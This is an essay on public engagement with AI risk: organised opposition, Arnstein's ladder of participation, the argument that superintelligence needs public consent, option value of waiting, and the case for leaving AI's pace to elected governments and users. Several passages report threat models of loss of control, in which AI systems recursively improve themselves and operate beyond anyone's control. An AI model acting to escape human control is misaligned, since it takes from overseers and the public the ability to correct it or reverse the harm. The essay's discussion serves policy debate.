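# Public engagement with AI risk: organised opposition and the public's say over irreversible change

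## What counts as opposition, participation and deliberation

A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier AI. Those companies largely decide what to train, how fast to go and when to release the result. Everyone else can influence these decisions indirectly, by voting, lobbying, suing, striking, marching, answering consultations or declining to buy. People have tried all of these against AI in the past few years, mostly over issues such as jobs, copyright and electricity bills. Much less of that effort has gone into the gravest danger some AI researchers describe, that advanced AI could do damage nobody could repair.

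That danger became public in September 2026. Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, accusing AI labs of "gambling with our lives", and that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI then called for slower development. President Trump dismissed the alarm as a hoax. Nearly everyone in the exchange ran an AI company, worked for one or held high office, and the public was mentioned mostly as the people at risk. Does anyone outside these groups oppose the building of advanced AI in an organised way? And why has the public had so small a part in decisions that may be irreversible? Both questions are easy to answer wrongly because people use "opposition", "participation" and "deliberation" loosely.

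### Concern, refusal, opposition and deliberation

Concern about AI risk is an attitude and doesn't commit anyone to a particular action. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote during those same ten days that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", while working for a company that builds it. A worried person may campaign, carry on as before, or join a lab in the hope of making the work safer. A survey that finds widespread worry therefore doesn't show what people will do about it.

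Refusal means deliberately not using AI, and it is rarer than non-use. Pew Research Center's *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (2026) found that 51% of US adults never use a chatbot. Of those, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, 54% worry about their personal information, 45% distrust of the answers, and 29% not knowing how. Among the non-users in an Italian survey, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), 151 people (40.5%) did not know that chatbots existed or could not work them, and 222 (59.5%) preferred not to use them or saw no point. Even the second group includes both people who object to chatbots and people who are just not interested. A clearer case of refusal is a Windows user who will not move to Windows 11 because of its built-in AI features.

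Organised opposition means groups with members, demands and sustained activity that try to stop, slow or restrict AI development. The Canadian researcher Blair Attard-Frost, whose views Computer Weekly reports, similarly holds that opting out for reasons of privacy or personal ethics counts as "counter-governance" only if it belongs to a wider effort to change how AI is governed. Cancelling a ChatGPT subscription is therefore individual refusal unless it is part of a campaign such as the QuitGPT boycott, which objects to political donations more than to AI itself. The British group Pull the Plug fits the definition better. According to the Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), it called a demonstration in London for 28 February 2026 and has since put up protest posters at OpenAI's office there.

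Other writers define opposition more broadly, which considerably changes how many people count as opponents. For the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, "AI resistance" can be individual or collective, organised or diffuse. That definition covers both an illustrator who alters pictures at home to make models trained on them go wrong and the Hollywood writers who struck for 148 days in 2023. HIIG's *AI resistance* (2025) also lists five reasons why people resist: lost livelihoods, opaque or biased systems, safety, threats to democracy, and environmental damage. Its example of a safety concern is faulty medical diagnosis, and human extinction does not appear. Widespread opposition to AI could therefore include little opposition to its irreversible risks.

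Opposition to AI policy is a separate category. In *AI Countergovernance*, Attard-Frost, Brandusescu and colleagues (2025) describe the fight over Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill the government tabled in 2022. Unions, advocacy organisations and researchers wrote open letters, filed briefs and testified in committee. Attard-Frost and colleagues say this helped stall the bill until it died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, which left Canada without such a law. The opponents were organised, but they wanted a better law. They objected that the bill was too narrow and that its drafters had listened mainly to industry.

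Deliberation is the only one of the four that requires no particular view of AI. It means weighing reasons and evidence with other people before reaching a judgement, rather than just giving an opinion when asked. It usually takes place in a citizens' panel, a group of ordinary people, normally picked by lot, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. A citizens' assembly is a larger panel with a public mandate, usually sitting over several weekends. Pull the Plug marches against AI companies and also demands citizens' assemblies on how to govern AI. Members of such an assembly, unlike the marchers, are supposed not to have made up their minds beforehand.

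A society may well need both deliberation and opposition, and a company does not face opposition just by hosting a discussion. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* notes that companies seeking public input rely heavily on the deliberative model, in which people work towards consensus in an orderly way, and argues that citizens also need room to challenge what the powerful have decided.

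### Participation and Arnstein's ladder

Public participation is any channel through which people who are not officials or experts can influence a decision, from answering a consultation to voting in a referendum. The definition is deliberately broad and covers channels that give people very different amounts of power. The standard way to sort them comes from Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), which ranks participation in eight rungs by how much citizens can determine the outcome. Arnstein drew on American programmes for poor neighbourhoods, and had advised the federal government on one of them.

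On the two lowest rungs of Arnstein's ladder, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings and committees to win people's support or correct their attitudes. Arnstein called this non-participation. She called the next three rungs "tokenism". Informing means that officials give citizens information without a channel for reply. Consultation asks for opinions through surveys, meetings and hearings, but doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them. Placation lets citizens sit on committees and give advice, but officials still decide. Citizens begin to gain power only at partnership, where they negotiate with officials under rules that neither side can change alone. With delegated power, citizens hold most of the votes on a particular programme, and with citizen control they run it.

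Arnstein's examples show why she ranked consultation so low. In New Haven, officials drew up a plan without the residents, then asked them at a meeting for a show of hands on each part, such as a health clinic, and called that participation. In surveys, poor mothers repeatedly said they wanted small playgrounds, but most did not know what else was on offer. Arnstein suspected that many would have ranked the playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible. This difference between an opinion and a deliberated judgement matters for every poll about AI.

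Philadelphia is an example from the other half of the ladder. Residents there rejected the city's application for federal money and rewrote the section on their own role. They won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for staff and organising, and a rule that no plan could go to the city council until they had reviewed it and settled any differences. Only about fifteen of the first seventy-five cities in the programme shared power to any significant degree, and in all but one of those, angry residents forced the change. Arnstein concluded that the powerless generally have to take power because nobody hands it over. Her evidence comes from one programme in one decade, and she was openly partisan, but her claim matters for AI because it is close to what advocates of a mass campaign believe.

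A binding say is participation whose result the decision-maker is legally or formally committed to follow. The rungs up to and including placation do not qualify, however many people take part. Partnership qualifies to the extent that its rules bind decision-makers. In Philadelphia they bound the planners, but the council kept a final veto. The top two rungs qualify within the area they cover.

Arnstein's ladder ranks participation by how much power the public has, not by how well people deliberate. Voters can decide a referendum without having discussed the question, and an assembly's advice can be shelved after months of deliberation. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) sets the ladder beside a typology by the political scientist Archon Fung, which separates who takes part, how they deliberate and what authority they have. The ladder's top rung, citizen control, is not obviously the best.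 Arnstein took seriously the arguments against it, including higher cost, fragmented services and new opportunists replacing the old.

*The Right to AI* (2025) places users of AI no higher on the ladder than informing or consultation. *The urban right to AI* (2026) counts user surveys, one-off consultations and even transparency reports as tokenism if they create no enforceable right to influence anything. Mushkani's map of 131 participatory AI projects is a little more encouraging, because it includes only projects with a documented way for affected people to influence decisions. These people mostly help to define the problem, evaluate the system or oversee it, and seldom help to develop or train the model. The map covers mainly public, civic and humanitarian work, so it offers little evidence about frontier companies.

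Those companies do use the language of democracy. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI writes that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, "must be democratically governed". It also publishes internal figures so that the public can debate them, which counts as informing on Arnstein's ladder. The same document reports that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems, but those people work at OpenAI.

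### What developers are building, and what could not be undone

OpenAI says it aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It reports that it already has an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. The next system would set its own research questions (Fortune, 2026). By mid-August 2026, AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work at OpenAI for every workday by a human researcher. If AI systems came to design and train their own successors with little human help, this would be recursive self-improvement. Many expect it to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. According to Quartz, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of systems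 smarter than Nobel laureates and working at machine speed.

OpenAI also writes that it does not yet know how to complete this process safely while keeping the systems aligned with what people intend.

An irreversible change is one that cannot be undone without unacceptable harm or expense. Extinction is the plainest example, and loss of control is another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree about how likely this is, and some think it could plausibly lead to extinction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases in which people passively cede control, presumably through a series of convenient steps. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025)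 adds lasting disempowerment and a collapse of civilisation too severe for recovery.

Lasting concentration of power is harder to classify. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, argues that investment in AI is already about "hoarding power for the few". That complaint is about present politics, and politics can still reverse the concentration of power. The concentration would become irreversible if the owners of AI systems no longer needed the workers, soldiers and taxpayers whose refusal has checked rulers in the past.

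A badly sited data centre can do real harm by draining local water, pushing up electricity prices and keeping the neighbours awake, but the decision to build it can be reversed. In Buckinghamshire, the British government withdrew planning permission for a data centre that residents had campaigned against. Even after construction, courts can award damages and owners can shut a site down. Most public decision-making relies on being able to correct mistakes after seeing who they hurt. An irreversible change can't be corrected this way, so any say the public has must come beforehand.

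Nobody proposes extinction, so the public would be judging a decision to train or release a system that carries some chance of causing it. People who put that chance near zero will not see the decision as irreversible. If people cede control gradually, there may also be no single moment at which to hold a vote.

### Three positions and the facts they turn on

Advocates of public consent hold that nobody may take a step that risks everyone's life or freedom unless the public has agreed to it. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the people's consent.

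Some people would leave the pace of AI development to elected governments, experts and users. They answer that voters already choose who governs, that specialists understand the risks better, and that customers can stop using a product. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta makes a related argument, that each lab should set its own pace because liability for harm gives it a strong reason to be careful.

Advocates of a mass campaign believe that neither companies nor governments will slow down until a large movement pressures them to. They distrust the companies' talk of restraint, which the Stop AI movement calls empty words, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up*.

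Part of this dispute is about values, and no evidence will settle whether consent is owed. But much of it depends on six questions of fact.

1. How large is the organised opposition? The answer depends heavily on whether residents fighting a data centre and writers fighting for their contracts count as part of one movement with people who fear extinction.
2. How deep does concern run? The test is salience, meaning how much an issue weighs with people when nobody prompts them, for instance when they decide how to vote. Shallow concern would be poor fuel for a campaign.
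3. Why is deliberation about irreversible change so thin? People may be uninterested, or content to trust experts, or convinced that they have no influence, or nobody may have invited them. Only the last of these is easy to fix.
4. Do campaigns work? The Canadian bill failed after a campaign, which is weaker than failing because of one, and blocking a law is in any case different from slowing a technology.
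5. Do lay people judge well once they have time and evidence? If they do not, the case for leaving matters to experts gains a lot. If they do, "it's too technical" stops being a reason to leave them out.
6. Can any mechanism reach the decisions that matter? In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were each releasing a new model roughly every four to six weeks, about the time a citizens' assembly might need for its hearings. Anthropic has proposed a conditional pause, that is, a halt to training more capable frontier AI that takes effect only if the other leading developers also stop. Citizens of one country could vote for such a pause unanimously and still not get it.

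## The case that irreversible steps need public consent

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares the head of an AI company to a taxi driver at a canal bridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks the passengers whether to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would say no. Häggström points out that Sam Altman of OpenAI, by contrast, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives a new model might endanger.

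Written out in full, the argument behind this comparison is:

1. Leading developers and many researchers say that advanced AI carries a real chance of permanent catastrophe.
2. Nobody may impose such a risk on people without their consent, or at least without authorisation through a procedure they can accept.
3. No such procedure has authorised anyone to build superintelligence.
4. So developers should wait until one has.

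The conclusion follows if the three claims before it are true, and people dispute all three.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, turned this argument into a political demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in".

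More than 700 people had signed the open letter by its launch on 22 October, according to Space Daily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The Future of Life Institute now counts 134,015 signatures. The early signatories included five Nobel laureates, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Prince Harry and Meghan. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* also lists former advisers from both sides of American politics, including Donald Trump's adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's adviser Susan Rice. That breadth is unusual, but the signatories are self-selected, so their number shows little about what everyone else would accept.

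Russell says the Statement isn't a ban in the usual sense and only requires adequate safety measures. That describes its scientific condition well, but the Statement also requires public buy-in, so it would still prohibit a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe if the public didn't want it. It doesn't specify how strong the buy-in must be, which public has to give it, or whether a poll would be enough or a vote is needed.

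The institute published a poll of Americans on the same day. Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that 64% thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's co-founder, said that AI developers had never asked humanity whether this was OK, and added, "We did". That overstates what the poll did, since it covered only one country and a poll is only consultation on Arnstein's ladder. Max Tegmark, the institute's president at the time, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have based this on the finding that only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development, so his 95% would include anyone who had no opinion.

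### How real the risk is

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a one-sentence call to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Warnings have since become more specific. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories see a real risk that once AI automates AI research, its capabilities will grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself without constraint, as Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

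Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%, and Torres attributes a figure of 25% to Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 37.8% and 51.4% of 2,778 AI researchers surveyed saw at least a 10% chance of consequences as serious as human extinction, although a majority were optimistic. These figures are judgements about something that has never happened, so nobody can check them against a track record.

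Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, rejects the premise. To Vima reports that he thinks systems built on large language models will never rival human intelligence, and that the intelligence of today's systems is closer to a cat's. That comparison is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's automated research intern, which already carries out some research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. But a system can be brilliant at research without having any tendency to seize control, so its skill alone doesn't show how dangerous it is.

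The case for consent can hold even if the size of the risk is quite uncertain, provided the risk is well above zero. The case is stronger because the people taking the risk believe it is real. A driver who thinks a jump has a 1% chance of killing the passengers should ask them first, even if the jump later turns out to have been safe.

### Whose consent, and to how much risk

In political theory, the all-affected principle holds that anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray, *The All-Affected Principle*, 2024). Its appeal is that people who have no say in decisions that shape their lives are subject to forces they can't control (Warren, *The All Affected Interests Principle*, 2017).

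The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is hard to apply. In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin started from the problem that a group can't vote on who belongs to it without already knowing who may vote. The principle seems to solve this, but who is affected depends on what the voters decide. Goodin's solution was to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which comes close to giving everybody on Earth a vote on everything. Critics object that such a broad principle can't distinguish one democracy's members from another's, as it was meant to, and that most questions should be decided locally or nationally.

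The principle is unusually easy to apply to superintelligence, because extinction would affect everyone and nobody has to work out who counts as affected. Obtaining consent is harder, because democracies are territorial. American voters can authorise risks to Americans, but it is hard to see how they could authorise a risk to Nigerians. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), accepts this implication and asks for the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population", which no existing institution could collect.

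Equal votes might not be the right rule. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby examine whether people should get more votes on decisions that affect them more. Everyone has a life to lose, but some stand to gain more than others. A terminally ill patient might reasonably accept a high risk for the medicine that superintelligence could bring, while a healthy twenty-year-old has decades to lose.

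**Everyday risks.** Almost everything people do puts someone else in some danger. The blogger Nicholas Decker notes in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that drivers may run someone over and that a conversation can pass on the flu. If nobody could impose any risk without consent, life would stop, which philosophers call the problem of paralysis. Part of the reply is that drivers impose similar risks on one another, all benefit from the roads, and follow traffic laws that voters can change. The other part is that some risks are too small to object to. Häggström wouldn't object to a one in 10³⁰ chance that a new model ends civilisation, since crossing a street probably carries a greater risk of setting off a global catastrophe.

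There has to be a threshold for acceptable risk, but there is no agreement on where it lies. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest chance of extinction from AI that a person would accept their "Faust parameter", and sets his own at 2%. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), suggest less than 0.001% per century. Even a one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,000 expected deaths in a population of eight billion, which Häggström considers an awful lot for a single product. Technical expertise can help to estimate the risk, but it can't show how much risk other people ought to accept, which is probably the best reason for putting the question to the public.

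The threshold also has to cover the whole course of development. If each release carried an independent 2% risk of human extinction, humanity would probably be extinct after 35 releases. At their mid-2026 pace, OpenAI and Anthropic alone would make that many releases in about a year and a half to two years. If people consented to one model at a time, they could therefore face a total risk that nobody had agreed to.

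Informed consent in medicine lets each patient refuse. If each of eight billion people could refuse a large project, one refusal would stop it, and the railways would never have been built. Häggström therefore gives up the medical standard and asks for "democratically legitimate collective consent". This is a serious concession, because people who vote no would still bear the risk.

Outvoted minorities usually accept the result because they can try again at the next election, which nobody could do after an extinction. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, argues that even an ideal democracy should face some limits on what it may decide, and betting everyone's life looks like a good candidate for such a limit. But if no majority could ever authorise the bet, it would be permanently banned, and the ban would also be imposed on people who had not agreed to it.

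In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) stresses what people would lose if superintelligence were not built. He compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, because everyone now alive is going to die. If people have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400, then launching it raises life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The calculation counts only people alive today, and it treats a small chance of a very long life as a fair exchange for a likely early death. Häggström doubts that many people would accept that exchange, and complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent".

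Häggström is right about the omission. Surgeons ask their patients first, however good the odds, so Bostrom's own analogy supports asking the public. Someone could put his calculation to voters as an argument for saying yes. But it also points to a weakness in the case for consent, which tends to treat waiting as neutral. Some people who might otherwise have lived would die during a delay, and nobody would have asked them either. A vote between building and waiting would at least give the same say to people endangered by building and people endangered by waiting.

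Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later, and nobody can poll them. Torbjörn Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, argues that this isn't a problem for the all affected principle because we can't affect people who live several generations from now. The usual reasoning is that any large decision today changes who will be born, so a different choice would produce different people rather than make the same people better or worse off. This answers the objection in theory, but it will satisfy few who care about the future. A more practical reply is that people who can't speak for themselves have the most to gain if the living keep options open. Häggström prefers to leave distant generations out of the argument, since the danger to people now alive is reason enough to ask them.

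### Who has been asked so far

In a 2016 interview that Torres quotes, Altman said OpenAI was working on a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a new governance board. OpenAI never did this, and Torres describes a board made up of Altman, other current and former executives, a retired general and a computer scientist. In October 2026, Devin Kim, president of the Center for AI Safety, said that AI development had not yet faced "any meaningful democratic input or public accountability".

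Governments have done more, but they have not consulted the public. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, outside assessments and a board committee to receive the findings. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* calls it effectively self-regulation. A week earlier, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway had declared that AI must stay under human control, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. None of the elected leaders who spoke at the UN had asked their publics whether anyone should build superintelligence, although one could say that they spoke for those publics.

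Elected representatives could decide directly whether to allow superintelligent AI by voting on a bill to prohibit it, though only for their own country. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti reports that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced such a bill on 8 September 2026, with cross-party support, and that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced another in the United States. Miotti runs ControlAI, a group that lobbies for such laws.

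A government that lets AI companies carry on has won an ordinary election, but whether that provides enough authorisation is disputed. Häggström argued in 2025 that consent would require election campaigns centred on AI risk and voters who understood that risk, and that the world had neither.

### Why irreversibility adds weight

Citizens in a democracy can normally withdraw their consent to a policy after it has begun, and *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that governments owe their legitimacy partly to this ability. An irreversible step removes it, so the step's legitimacy has to depend entirely on authorisation given beforehand.

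There is also an economic reason to be careful, independent of democracy. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. Development can't be undone, but people who wait can still build later, when they may know more about what the wilderness is worth. Economists call the value of this chance to learn quasi-option value, or more loosely the option value of waiting, and a calculation that ignores it undervalues waiting. According to the OECD, it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to gather new information.

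An example with invented numbers shows how they work together. Suppose a project has an 80% chance of gaining 100 and a 20% chance of permanently losing 300. Waiting would reduce the gain by 10.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 | 20 |
| Wait, find out which case holds, and proceed only if it is the good one | 0.8 × 90 | 72 |
| Wait, find out nothing, and proceed anyway | 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 300 | 12 |
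| Act now, if the damage could be repaired so that the loss came to only 20 | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 20 | 76 |

Waiting for an answer is worth more than three times as much as acting now, although acting now, at 20, is still better than doing nothing. If the damage could be repaired easily, acting now would be best, because one could try the project and fix what went wrong. Waiting would also be a waste if it taught us nothing, but it doesn't have to be certain to teach us something. With these numbers, waiting is better as long as it has more than about a 13% chance of revealing which case holds.

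The argument therefore depends on whether people would learn anything from a delay. The same is true of Bostrom's more detailed model. When safety research makes almost no progress, launching early is usually best in the model because waiting brings no benefit, and when progress is very fast, a short wait is enough. The longest delays come in between, and most are still under ten years. By contrast, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a postponement that could last decades, and acknowledges that this would forgo some benefits and create some risk of authoritarian rule.

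AI also differs from the example because it can be developed by degrees, rather than through a single choice between building everything and building nothing. The economist Michael Hanemann showed in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) that some of the standard results need changing in such cases. Researchers may learn more about controlling powerful systems by studying slightly weaker ones than by stopping work. In many scenarios, Bostrom therefore favours moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Whether that is prudent depends on whether the dangerous step comes at deployment or earlier, during training.

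An option is also worthless to someone who can't use it. The 72 in the table holds only if whoever discovers the bad case can still refuse to go ahead. A company that fears its competitors, or a country that fears China, may learn that a system is dangerous and build it anyway. The 1,224 employees had this in mind when they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They wanted a slowdown to be possible, but did not ask for one now.

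This calculation doesn't depend on democracy, since a prudent dictator would wait too. Requiring consent gives the delay a second purpose, which is to find out whether people want to take the risk once they understand the odds. Safety research can't answer that, so someone would have to organise a way to ask the public. If nobody did, the delay could end with better science but no more authority to proceed than before.

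## The case for leaving the pace to elected governments, experts and users

Democracies already consult the public through elections. People who would leave the pace of AI to existing institutions start from this point, and they don't see why one technology needs its own procedure. The other arguments for this position, about users, expertise and the harms of delay, come from different people and sometimes conflict.

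### Elections as a form of consent

Dean Ball, the main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive". The people have an impulse, and the government responds. On this view, if a government hasn't slowed AI, that is because the public hasn't yet pushed hard enough, not because the government is ignoring it.

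Industry figures made a related point in early 2026, after Anthropic refused a Pentagon contract that did not rule out mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. Fortune reported that Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, said such choices belong "in the hands of the people", acting through elected leaders, and that the alternative was a "corporatocracy". Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI signed a Pentagon deal hours after Anthropic's refusal, was surprised that critics trusted unelected executives more than officials who answer to voters, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026). TechRadar's *‘Find a way to work together’* reports that he wants the biggest national-security decisions to go through "a democratically elected process", not through him or the head of another lab.

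Luckey and Altman were talking about military use, but the same principle applies to the pace of development. If a company shouldn't overrule an elected government, it is hard to see why a panel of a hundred people picked by lot should, since nobody can vote them out. Officials can also use such panels for show. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) accuse the European Union of doing this with its panels on virtual worlds and AI. The demand for special consent is also new. A reader commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, ever had both scientific consensus and strong public support before people built it.

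Elected governments can act when they want to. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. According to NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*, President Trump says the government already has "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies and that the only safeguard the country needs is a strong and smart president. But officials had to use export-control law for the ban, because the United States has no safety law written for AI. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) notes that Congress has not attempted a comprehensive one and that even narrow bills have failed over the years. The problem extends beyond the United States. *Protecting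 democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* (Bergamini, 2026), a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, finds that efforts to bring AI under democratic rules are falling behind the technology.

The best reply to the argument from representation is that elections bundle many issues, so a party can win without majority support for its policy on any of them. Suppose Party A wants AI to develop quickly and Party B wants to slow it down. Five voters each choose the party they agree with on most issues.

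| Voter | Agrees on AI with | Agrees on taxes with | Agrees on health care with | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B | A |
| 2 | A | B | A | A |
| 3 | B | A | A | A |
| 4 | B | B | B | B |
| 5 | B | B | B | B |

In a five-voter election, Party A can win by three votes to two even though three voters, not always the same three, prefer Party B on each issue, including AI. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. Real elections are rarely this extreme, but a milder version is common. In *Issue Unbundling via Citizens' Initiatives*, Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate (2008) used a formal model to argue that when an issue doesn't decide many people's votes, policy on it can drift away from what the majority wants.

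AI looks like one of those issues. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, cites an October 2026 poll in which less than 1% of the electorate named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress. Yet the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that 67% of adults disapprove of Trump's handling of AI. About four in ten trust neither party on the subject, so many of the dissatisfied have nobody obvious to vote for. The Cato Institute thinks AI debates are likely to stall at the federal level, even after the Democrats won both chambers in November.

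This reply refutes the claim that winning an ordinary election authorises a government to let companies build superintelligence. It doesn't show that a referendum or a citizens' assembly would do better, because a legislature can also separate the issue from others by voting on a single bill. Defenders of representation ought to welcome such a vote. They also ought to object to the present arrangement, in which elected officials have mostly handed the decision back to the companies. This is close to the corporate control that Luckey warned about. Trump's order of June 2026 lets developers choose whether the government reviews their new models. His former AI adviser, the investor David Sacks, told the companies that if they wanted to slow down they should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

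### What more than a billion users have agreed to

More than a billion people have chosen to use AI. Economists often treat people's choices as better evidence of what they want than their answers to pollsters, an idea called revealed preference. On this view, someone who says that AI is moving too fast and then asks a chatbot to plan a holiday has shown that using AI matters more to them than slowing it down.

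The Cato Institute argues along these lines about false information. It calls voters and internet users "quite discerning" and would rather rely on the market, platforms and users than have the government act as referee. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), Altman applied similar reasoning to AI development as a whole, arguing that releasing systems gradually lets people work out together what they want while the stakes are still fairly low.

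Users sometimes punish a company. After OpenAI signed its Pentagon deal, critics urged people to leave ChatGPT for Claude, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store, according to Kahn. But those people moved from one frontier developer to another, so the companies could learn something from the switch about users' views on surveillance and weapons, but not about how fast users wanted them to develop AI.

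AI use can also rise without approval rising. The *2026 Annual US Consumer Survey* (2026) by Goodwater Capital, an investment firm, found that 24% of Americans use AI every day, ten points more than a year earlier, and that concern had grown along with use. Gallup figures that Weinberg reproduces show that the share of Generation Z who use AI at least rarely rose from 79% to 81% between 2025 and 2026, while the share who are angry about it rose from 22% to 31%. People can use AI and want it regulated without contradiction. The Los Angeles Times quotes Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who regularly uses AI to write assignments and wants the government to regulate it.

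People can use a product without agreeing to what its maker builds next. A subscriber weighs the monthly price against help with homework or spreadsheets. The danger from a future model doesn't affect that choice, because it falls on everyone whether or not they subscribe, and one person cancelling wouldn't noticeably reduce it. Someone could therefore pay for a chatbot and still vote for a pause in AI development, just as drivers can buy petrol and vote for a carbon tax.

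So people's use of AI products shows that they value them, but it isn't evidence of consent. Any law that took those products away would be a real loss to their users.

### Unstable opinions and contagious alarm

People who trust users to judge a chatbot can still doubt that users can judge the risk of extinction. Users know from experience whether a tool has saved them an hour, but nobody has experience of superintelligence. Decades of research also suggest that people will answer survey questions about unfamiliar things without having much of an opinion.

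The classic evidence comes from the political scientist Philip Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*. Researchers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 65% took the same side in successive interviews, when 50% would have done so by tossing a coin. If some people had firm views and everyone else answered at random, only about 30% had a firm view, because that 30% would repeat their answers and half of the other 70% would do so by chance, which makes 65%.

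Converse also tested whether people were answering at random or changing their minds. If people were gradually changing their views, answers four years apart should match less well than answers two years apart. On whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, answers matched about equally well over both intervals.

Political scientists still argue about how much of this instability comes from the people and how much from the questions. Christopher Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, argued that vague questions produce erratic answers even from people with settled views, and that opinions look far more stable after correcting for this. The newsletter The Argument, quoted by tech-for-dev, defends the public on different grounds. It says so many people use AI daily that their scepticism isn't an ill-informed reaction to something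 they have never seen. Daily use is a good reason to take people's views on chatbots seriously, but a weak reason to rely on their views about superintelligence, which nobody has seen.

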